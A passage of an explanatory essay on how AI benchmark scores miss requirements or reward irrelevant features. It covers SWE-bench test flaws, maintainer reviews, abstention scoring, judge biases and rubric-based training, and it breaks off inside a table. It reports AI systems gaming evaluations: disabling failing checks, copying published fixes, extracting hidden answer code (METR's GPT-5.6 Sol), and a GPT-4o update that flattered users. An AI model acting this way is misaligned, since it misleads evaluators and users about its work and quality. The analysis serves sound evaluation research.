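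Of the 25 tasks, 12 were rated full, 10 partial and 3 none. In the 13 rated partial or none, an agent could change content that the source determines and still pass every public test.

Some of the gaps are large. In a task about archiving support tickets, Hua and colleagues wrote a script that passed all 14 tests without ever contacting the ticketing system. It uploaded a file with headers but no rows and reported zero archived tickets. In a task about abandoned shopping carts, no test compares the email's recipient with the customers who abandoned their carts, and the tests require only a dollar sign as evidence of the cart's total. For a customer report task, the tests check that the health scores agree with the report's own counts but not that the counts are right, so an agent could invent the counts as long as the scores matched them.

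Eleven of the 13 tasks with gaps produce a collection of records, while ten of the 12 without gaps produce a single record or value. This is probably because testing one value takes one line of code, whereas testing a collection requires working out what every row should contain.

Even the "full" tasks have omissions that the count doesn't include. Five of them print a confirmation, such as a ticket number, that no test checks. In a task about customers who are leaving, the tests would not catch an agent that also changed other customers' records. The public grading program also passes a task as long as no test fails, so a test skipped because of a service error doesn't lower the score.

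A second author coded all 25 tasks without seeing the first author's codes, and the two agreed on 21. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73. They settled the four disagreements by adopting the second author's code three times and the first author's once. Three of the disputed tasks ended up as partial and one as full, so the count of 13 would have stayed between 10 and 14 however they had settled them.

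They then clarified the definitions, and a third author, coding independently, matched the settled codes on all 25 tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same tasks had prompted the clarifications, as the paper acknowledges. A better test would have outsiders use the definitions to code new tasks.

Hua and colleagues confirmed the gaps by running scripts in only two of the 13 tasks. For the rest they relied on reading the code, which is reasonable for short test files but could miss something. They took the tasks from a public mirror because the official repository returned access errors in October 2026. The audit doesn't cover APEX-SWE's Observability tasks, in which agents diagnose failures in running systems, so 13 in 25 is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, let alone for benchmarks in general.

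### Grant reviews and Treasury figures

Hua and colleagues examined one public task from each of the other two benchmarks, GDPval and OfficeQA Pro. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its tasks require deliverables such as documents and spreadsheets, which experts compare with the work of human professionals. In the GDPval task they chose, the model acts as a federal grant manager and must produce a tool for assessing the risk posed by applicants. The task also has a public 54-point rubric.

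The rubric checks headings, length, topics and citations of the federal rules, but not whether the tool works for all types of applicant, which the prompt requires. It also requires a yes/no question on every topic, even though the prompt makes an exception for conflicts of interest. A model that followed the prompt could therefore lose points, which would be worse than leaving a requirement unchecked. Experts who compare whole documents may notice both problems, so they weaken rubric scores more than GDPval's main results.

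OfficeQA Pro tests whether a model can find and combine figures from a large collection of US Treasury Bulletins. One task is to compare defense spending in 1940 and 1953, adjusted for inflation. The model has to find monthly figures in the Bulletins, add them up and apply a consumer price index from an outside source. The score depends only on whether the final number matches the reference answer, within a tolerance. The score leaves out whether the monthly totals and the index value are correct, and whether the model used the Bulletins at all.

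This omission seems less serious than the missing check in APEX-SWE. A model that used the wrong months or the wrong index would usually get the wrong final number, so the score indirectly reflects the steps it leaves out. But a model might also remember the answer or work it out from figures found elsewhere, and the benchmark is presented as a test of reasoning grounded in the documents. Hua and colleagues suggest asking for the cited tables and extracted values along with the answer. The results could then include both the number of correct answers and the number that were also grounded.

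These cases cover only one task from each benchmark, so they show what a gap can look like but not how often GDPval or OfficeQA Pro has one. Describing the cases also took some judgment. When a second author independently described the three benchmark cases, 7 of the 12 entries agreed fully with the first version and the other 5 in part. With clearer definitions, a third author fully matched 10 of the 12.

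### Must every benchmark omit something?

No test covers everything, which practically follows from the theory of the ultimate criterion. A benchmark's designers could defend an omission on these grounds, but the same defense would excuse any omission, including the missing comparison with users.csv. Hua and colleagues offer a rule for deciding when the defense is good, based on where the unchecked requirement comes from.

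A requirement that a benchmark doesn't check is an evaluation gap if it appears in the task materials, including the instructions and the reference solution, or, failing that, in what the benchmark claims to measure. If the requirement comes only from an analyst's knowledge of how such work is normally done, its absence marks a scope boundary. The score can then still support the benchmark's own claim, but not a broader claim about the work.

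| Benchmark task | What the score does not check | Where the requirement comes from | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, file upload | Uploaded rows match users.csv | Task | Evaluation gap |
| OfficeQA Pro, defense spending | Monthly totals and price index | Task | Evaluation gap |
| OfficeQA Pro, defense spending | Use of the Bulletins | Benchmark's claim | Evaluation gap |
| GDPval, grant tool (rubric) | All applicant types, conflict-of-interest exception | Task | Evaluation gap |
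| GDPval, grant tool | Approval, archiving and audit trail | Analyst's knowledge of grant work | Scope boundary |

The reply works for the last row. A real grant office would need someone to approve the tool and file it, but the GDPval task is only to produce the document, so its designers don't have to simulate the rest of the office. The reply fails for the upload task, because the APEX-SWE instructions included uploading users.csv and one extra check was enough to see whether the agent had done it. Some requirements fall between these cases because the task states them but checking them would take a lot of work. Designers can then narrow the claim they make for the score, which Hua and colleagues accept as an alternative to adding the check.

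A weakness of the rule is that designers can turn an evaluation gap into a scope boundary by requiring less of the system. If the refund agent's instructions include protecting customer data and the score doesn't measure this, the score has an evaluation gap. If the instructions never mention customer data, and the benchmark is presented only as a test of refund decisions, the same omission is a scope boundary, though the shop's customers are no better off. The omission is criterion deficiency whether or not anyone wrote the requirement down.

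Broad claims also make it harder to tell a gap from a boundary. GDPval claims to evaluate realistic, economically valuable work. Hua and colleagues put approval and archiving outside that claim, but a more literal reading of "realistic" could include them. Recording the source of each requirement at least lets other readers see the decision and dispute it. The rule is probably best understood as a way to decide who has to act. The benchmark's designers have to fix or disclose a gap, while anyone who wants to use the score for a wider purpose should treat a boundary as a warning.

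### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge

Work outside a benchmark's scope can matter a great deal in practice. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real issues in open-source software projects. An agent gets a copy of the code and a description of a problem, and automated tests check whether its change solves the problem. In the real projects, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it. Hua and colleagues note that the SWE-bench task does not include this review.

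METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities, has twice compared test results with human review. The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects rather than SWE-bench. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

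Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality faults. One did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get one of these four ready, about a third of the average time for doing a task from scratch. That is substantial extra work, but it also means that passing the tests had some value.

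Submissions that failed the tests had these problems of documentation, formatting and quality about as often as those that passed. METR found no strong correlation between passing the tests and the qualities the tests don't measure, so test results can't easily be used as a proxy for those qualities. But four passing submissions are far too few to settle the question. The projects also had unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not their maintainers.

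The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixed several of these problems. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by AI systems, covering 95 of the 500 issues. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and included GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

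Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a raw rate of 34 percent becomes an adjusted rate of 50 percent. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

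The maintainers' reasons fall into different categories under Hua and colleagues' rule. Some changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. If the task is only to fix the issue, good style and adherence to those standards are beyond a scope boundary. Other changes passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or did not resolve the issue. The task in SWE-bench is to resolve the issue, so missing such a failure is an evaluation gap.

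The omission may also affect how models rank. METR converted both sets of results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 ranked above Claude Opus 4 by the automated tests (39 minutes to 35) but below it by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes to 4). Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first by both, though its horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8. These estimates are shaky because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR also found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality, which makes the change of order more believable, though still uncertain.

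It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference in yearly improvement fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR considers the evidence that the gap exists strong, but the evidence that it is growing weak.

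A maintainer's decision is an actual criterion, like the combat pilots' nominations. Maintainers rejected 32 percent of changes that projects had already accepted, which suggests considerable inconsistency or standards that have changed since. They might also have recognized AI-written code by its style and judged it more harshly. They reviewed only one attempt from each model, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code, and says that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. It also warns that models newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet might perform differently.

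Tests can also reject valid changes. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, tests from pull requests can be too strict because they were written for one specific change. METR's main results assume that maintainers would reject everything the tests reject. In a small check of 27 issues, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change, and correcting for this made little difference.

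### Answers that admit uncertainty

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A false answer and "I don't know" therefore get the same score, although for most users a confident falsehood is much worse. The score is deficient because it leaves out whether the system declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading helps explain why language models continue to hallucinate plausible falsehoods.

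Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no answer, and a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p if it answers and 0 if it declines, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, it would on average score about 2.7 points and give about 997 false dates, while a model that declined to answer would score 0.

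On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) contrasts this with open questions, where guessing never lowers the expected score but raises it only if the model has some chance of being right. It finds that four widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for declining to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists others that grade answers as right or wrong with no credit for uncertainty, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench.

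OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24 percent of the questions, wrong on 75 percent and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22 percent, wrong on 26 percent and declined to answer 52 percent. A score that counts only correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

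One remedy is to subtract k points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability of answering correctly, the expected score for answering becomes p − k(1 − p), while declining still scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if p is at least k/(k + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, uses a k of 4, so a system should answer only when it is at least 80 percent confident. With a k of one third, a blind guess among four options has an expected score of 0.

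On SimpleQA, any penalty k above about 0.04 for each false answer reverses the ranking and puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a k of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini gets −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini gets −51, but a model that declined every question would get 0 and beat both. The right value of k depends on how much harm a false answer does in each use, so a single public benchmark can't set one value for everyone. Neither result comes from a test with this penalty, and both models might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned one.

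The same problem arises with rewards. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The trained model declined to answer 55.2 percent of questions on the PopQA benchmark and 27.5 percent on GPQA. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent on PopQA and from 49.4 to 60.9 percent on GPQA. Changing what is rewarded can therefore change how often a model guesses, which supports the mechanism Kalai and colleagues describe. The experiment doesn't show how much of the hallucination in existing models comes from benchmark grading.

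This reward accounts for honesty about uncertainty but leaves out helpfulness. It gives no extra credit for a useful answer, so a model that always declined to answer would get full marks on every question. The training procedure discouraged this with a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior.

Under Hua and colleagues' rule, a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining has an evaluation gap if its prompt tells the model to answer only if it knows, because declining is then part of the task. If the benchmark claims only to count how many questions a model can answer, the omission is a scope boundary, and the score may be valid for that claim. But Kalai and colleagues are concerned that when most of the main benchmarks share this boundary, developers who compete on them have little reason to teach a model to decline. A few separate tests for hallucination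 are unlikely to outweigh those benchmarks, so Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

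## Which irrelevant features do scores for AI systems reward?

A model can raise its score by guessing a name that hidden tests happen to require, by writing in a style that the judge rates highly, or by finding the answer without doing the task. A score that rewards any of these has criterion contamination. Often the same score is also deficient, because a missing check lets the irrelevant feature raise the score.

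### Tests that reject correct solutions

A model can't see the tests for a SWE-bench Verified task but must pass all of them, so tests that fit only the original developers' fix can reject other valid fixes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functions that the task description hadn't mentioned, and the other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous flaws.

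One task is to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the original developers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three.

The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where one would expect more faulty tests. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark if the other 362 are sound. METR's small check found only one wrongly rejected change in 27 issues, which also suggests that the problem is less common outside the hard tasks.

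If every model fails an unfair test, all their scores drop equally and the ranking doesn't change, but the ranking becomes less accurate when some models pass for irrelevant reasons. There is evidence that this happened. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software.

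Those 31 tasks are 6.2 percent of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31 successes, and some may have been good guesses. But the case shows how data contamination and a faulty test can reinforce each other, because remembering the original fix helps a model more when the tests accept no other fix.

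OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). A separate review by software engineers, with five engineers per task, classed 249 as broken (34.1 percent).

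OpenAI sorts the defects into four kinds, and the two terms of personnel psychology divide them fairly neatly:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Fault in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests require one way of implementing the solution | Contamination |
| Underspecified prompt | Tests require something that the task never stated and a model could not reasonably infer | Contamination |
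| Misleading prompt | The task points towards behavior that the tests reject | Contamination |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | Deficiency |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

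A model can still pass a broken task. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6 percent by the agents' count, or 65.9 percent by the engineers' count. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Lenient tests can explain only some of these passes, since the agents found low coverage to be the main problem in about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. In the rest, the model presumably made the same choices as the original developers, remembered them or copied them.

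OpenAI may also have missed many lenient tests, because it fully reviewed only the tasks its filter flagged, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sampled 100 tasks at random instead. It names lenient tests as the most common issue. One task was to let users with an invitation register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another task, the tests required a wrong answer, because the benchmark had copied them from a version of the software that still had the bug. The post relies heavily on analysis by the AI model Claude, and it also calls a different fault "the most common issue", so it is better evidence that lenient tests exist than of how common they are.

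### Judges that prefer length, jargon and flattery

Developers can't run an automated test on an essay or a piece of advice, so they use people, an AI judge or a reward model to pick the better of two answers. If long answers tend to win, the judge may be favoring length itself, or the long answers may contain more information. To find out which, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in length and as little else as possible.

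Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared these two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote set the human preference. Four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between the versions.

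The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7 percent. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5 percent and 20.9 percent. The reward models also chose the vague version in about 61 percent of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on vagueness more than half the time. The AI judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

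The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5 percent of the time, but in this case people liked it about as much. If human preference is the standard, favoring lists did not contaminate the scores on these questions, though it could on questions that need a connected argument.

The human standard is somewhat unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. For length it was 71.9 percent, so the three raters were unanimous on only about 16 percent of the pairs, even with ties and full splits excluded. An unbiased judge would often disagree with a two-to-one majority. The gap between the overall rates, 60.1 and 33.7 percent, is therefore better evidence of bias than disagreements over single pairs. Raters agreed much more about vagueness, but those raters were three of the paper's authors.

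The rewriting also did not hold quality perfectly fixed. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. The judges are fairly old models, and newer ones may have different biases.

The reward models probably learned some of these preferences from human choices. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, people chose the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one contained jargon. These preferences are modest, and in ordinary answers jargon may accompany real expertise. A reward model can learn that association and then favor jargon where the expertise is missing. In the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

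The same kind of model may be used to rank AI systems or to train them, so a biased judge can affect both. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that research on reward models and evaluation metrics faces the same problem of spurious correlations, but that the two fields seldom draw on each other. In his sample, fewer than 10 percent of the papers cited were from the other field.

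Asking a second AI judge may not help either. Gehrmann had several models decide whether a summary was supported by its source article, and their accuracy against human labels was between 70 and 74 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, more than the 73 percent agreement among human raters. This agreement isn't evidence that the models are accurate. Gehrmann takes it as a sign that they rely on similar features, but it doesn't prove a shared bias, because errors in the human labels could produce the same pattern.

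### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a product failure that ratings of this kind probably contributed to. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

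OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

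A hypothetical example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary reward by 1 point and raises its user rating by 2 points. If the primary reward has 80 percent of the weight and user ratings have 20 percent, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 points. If the split is 60 to 40, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, and training will encourage it even though neither signal has changed. This may be why each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

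The tests before release were deficient because none measured sycophancy, which OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. That trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a contaminant with the new reward and was unlikely to expose the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

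The case is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass the usual checks. It leaves more doubt about which reward made the model sycophantic, because OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the user ratings.

### How length and style adjustments work

Developers who discard a biased judge also lose whatever is useful in its ratings, so they often try to subtract the bias instead. Well-known examples are a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that controls for length, and a ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, that controls for style. A simple adjustment of this kind uses the regression

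log(p/(1 − p)) = θ_A − θ_B + β(ℓ_A − ℓ_B).

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers model A's answer to model B's, θ is the strength of each model, and ℓ is the length of each answer. The coefficient β measures how much extra length raises the odds of winning. The analyst can estimate β because the length difference between the two models' answers varies from question to question. To adjust the result, the analyst sets the length difference to zero and recalculates p. An adjustment for style adds similar terms for features such as headings, bold text and lists.

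Suppose model A's answers are always 200 words longer than model B's, and A wins 70 percent of comparisons, which is a log odds of about 0.85. If β, estimated from data on other models, is 0.3 per 100 words, length contributes 0.6 of this. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to a win rate of 56 percent, so length accounts for most of A's apparent advantage.

This is correct if the extra words are padding. But β measures the effect of everything that goes with length in the data, including useful detail. If half of β comes from detail that readers need, the analyst should subtract only 0.3, and A's adjusted win rate should be 63 percent. The analyst can't distinguish these cases from the regression alone. That requires comparing answers that differ in length but not in substance, as Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to do, or deciding how much detail the task needs.

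Adjusting a score to remove an irrelevant feature can make the score worse. The refund agent's score counts correct decisions and length but leaves out data protection, and its correlation with real performance is 0.50 when the three are independent. If agents that write longer replies also tend to protect data better, with a correlation of ρ between the two, the score's correlation with real performance becomes (1 + ρ)/2. Removing length still gives a correlation of 0.71, so the contaminated score is the better measure once ρ exceeds about 0.41. Length then serves as a proxy for data protection, at least until developers train on the score.

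The adjustment also needs to match the judge's preferences to people's, rather than make the judge indifferent. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version in only about a third of pairs, so a judge indifferent to length, which would pick it half the time, would still favor padding more than people do. For lists, indifference would remove a preference that people share.

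Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by retraining them. They took pairs of answers from the existing training data, exaggerated the unwanted feature in the rejected answer, and trained the models to prefer the other answer. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon. For length it fell by 3.4 points, but the improvement is uncertain because the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0.

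Disagreement rose by 4.7 points on lists and 3.8 points on sycophancy. Before retraining, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so there was no excess to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the result an overcorrection, which is plausible, but the intervals for both increases include zero. Average disagreement still fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the models did about as well as before on a general benchmark for reward models. Both methods correct only the features that somebody has thought to measure.

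### Success by a prohibited route

A model can also score well in a way that the evaluator meant to rule out. Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, divide such cases into two categories. In solution contamination, a model obtains information during the test that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

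CAISI found agents searching the internet for published solutions and reading newer versions of software that already contained the bug fix. In one of its examples of grader gaming, a model disabled a failing check in the code instead of fixing the underlying fault.

When a model looks up the right answer, the scoring rule may have no fault, as with leaked test items. But grader gaming depends on a deficient scoring rule, such as tests that don't check whether a fix works in general. The score then also depends on how readily a model looks for such gaps, which is a contaminant. The same missing check can therefore make the test deficient and contaminate comparisons between models.

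CAISI judges a solution by what the evaluator intended, even if the model broke no explicit rule. This makes sense for measurement, since an unintended solution misleads the evaluator even if the instructions never prohibited it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, notes that such loopholes effectively penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded through solution contamination in 0.1 percent of the logs and through grader gaming in 0.2 percent. On an internal set of cybersecurity tasks, grader gaming reached 4.8 percent. These figures are lower bounds because an AI tool searched the logs and may have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

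Models can differ in how often they pass tasks by fitting their code to the tests, even when the average rate is low. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five tasks that o4-mini had passed this way, and none for the four other models it examined. Five of 498 tasks is about one percentage point of o4-mini's score, which could decide a close comparison.

The effect can be much larger where answers are easy to find. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. After the firm substituted another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Copying by rivals may have lowered Codex's rank in the old index, but the new benchmark also has different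 tasks, so the change in rank doesn't measure the effect of copying alone.

METR met a more extreme case in June 2026, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

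| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have succeeded honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cheating is as good as solving the task |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Long tasks largely determine where a strong model's success rate falls to half, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative tasks. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this method put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

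The best treatment depends on the ultimate criterion. A company that wants work done within its rules can reasonably count every cheating attempt as a failure, because it can't use the result. For someone assessing what the model is capable of, 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

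METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the variation may come from the test itself. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

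## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a written rubric?

A judge who picks the better of two answers may favor length or jargon even if no one intended it. A written rubric should reduce this bias because it specifies which qualities to look for and how much weight to give each. Developers therefore use rubrics to train models on tasks with no single right answer, such as giving medical advice. But the rubric total is still only an actual criterion, and it can misrepresent an answer's quality if the judge applies the rubric wrongly or the rubric describes a good answer poorly.

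### How rubric-based training works

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an early account of the method. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely:

1. A person or, more often, a language model writes a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 criteria, using a reference answer as a guide.
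2. The policy writes several answers to the prompt (16 in their experiments) without seeing the rubric.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A formula turns these decisions into one reward per answer.
5. The training procedure makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and the loop starts again.

For a rubric with k criteria, the reward is

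R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each g is 1 if the verifier marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A criterion that describes something bad can have a negative weight. In one common version, an answer that avoids the bad thing earns the absolute value of that weight, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

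One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. It gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for the right dose, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only a partial correction, 3 for showing the calculation, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting one of the test results. A seventh criterion takes away 1 point for not mentioning the risks of overcorrection. A short answer with the formula, dose, calculation and data scores 16/23, or 0.70. An answer that covers everything scores 1.00, even if it adds false advice about another drug.

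The last step of the loop only compares answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues use GRPO, which subtracts the prompt's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the verifier wrongly marks the same criterion as met in all 16 answers, the mistake cancels out. The policy can learn from a mistake only if some of its answers trigger it and others don't.

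The method can work. In the best variant, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the formula. Compared with models trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10, this variant scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so the HealthBench gain may partly come from answers that suit this judge. The GPQA-Diamond gain is harder to explain that way.

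### Comparing the verifier with a stronger panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the gain in reward is real. The main model they trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They used either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts for training, and held out another 1,391 medical and 2,201 science prompts for testing. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection.

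In each domain they trained the policy twice with the same settings, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics but was not used in training. Any gap between the verifier's reward and the panel's scores therefore comes from how each applies the criteria.

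Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate to track this gap. At each checkpoint, taken every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the verifier credits but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

Suppose four criteria are newly credited, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If all three panel members reject the criterion worth 3 and one of those worth 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40 percent. If two of the three members also reject the criterion worth 5, the rate is still 40 percent, because only unanimous rejections count. A majority vote would make it 90 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

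| Domain | Verifier | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
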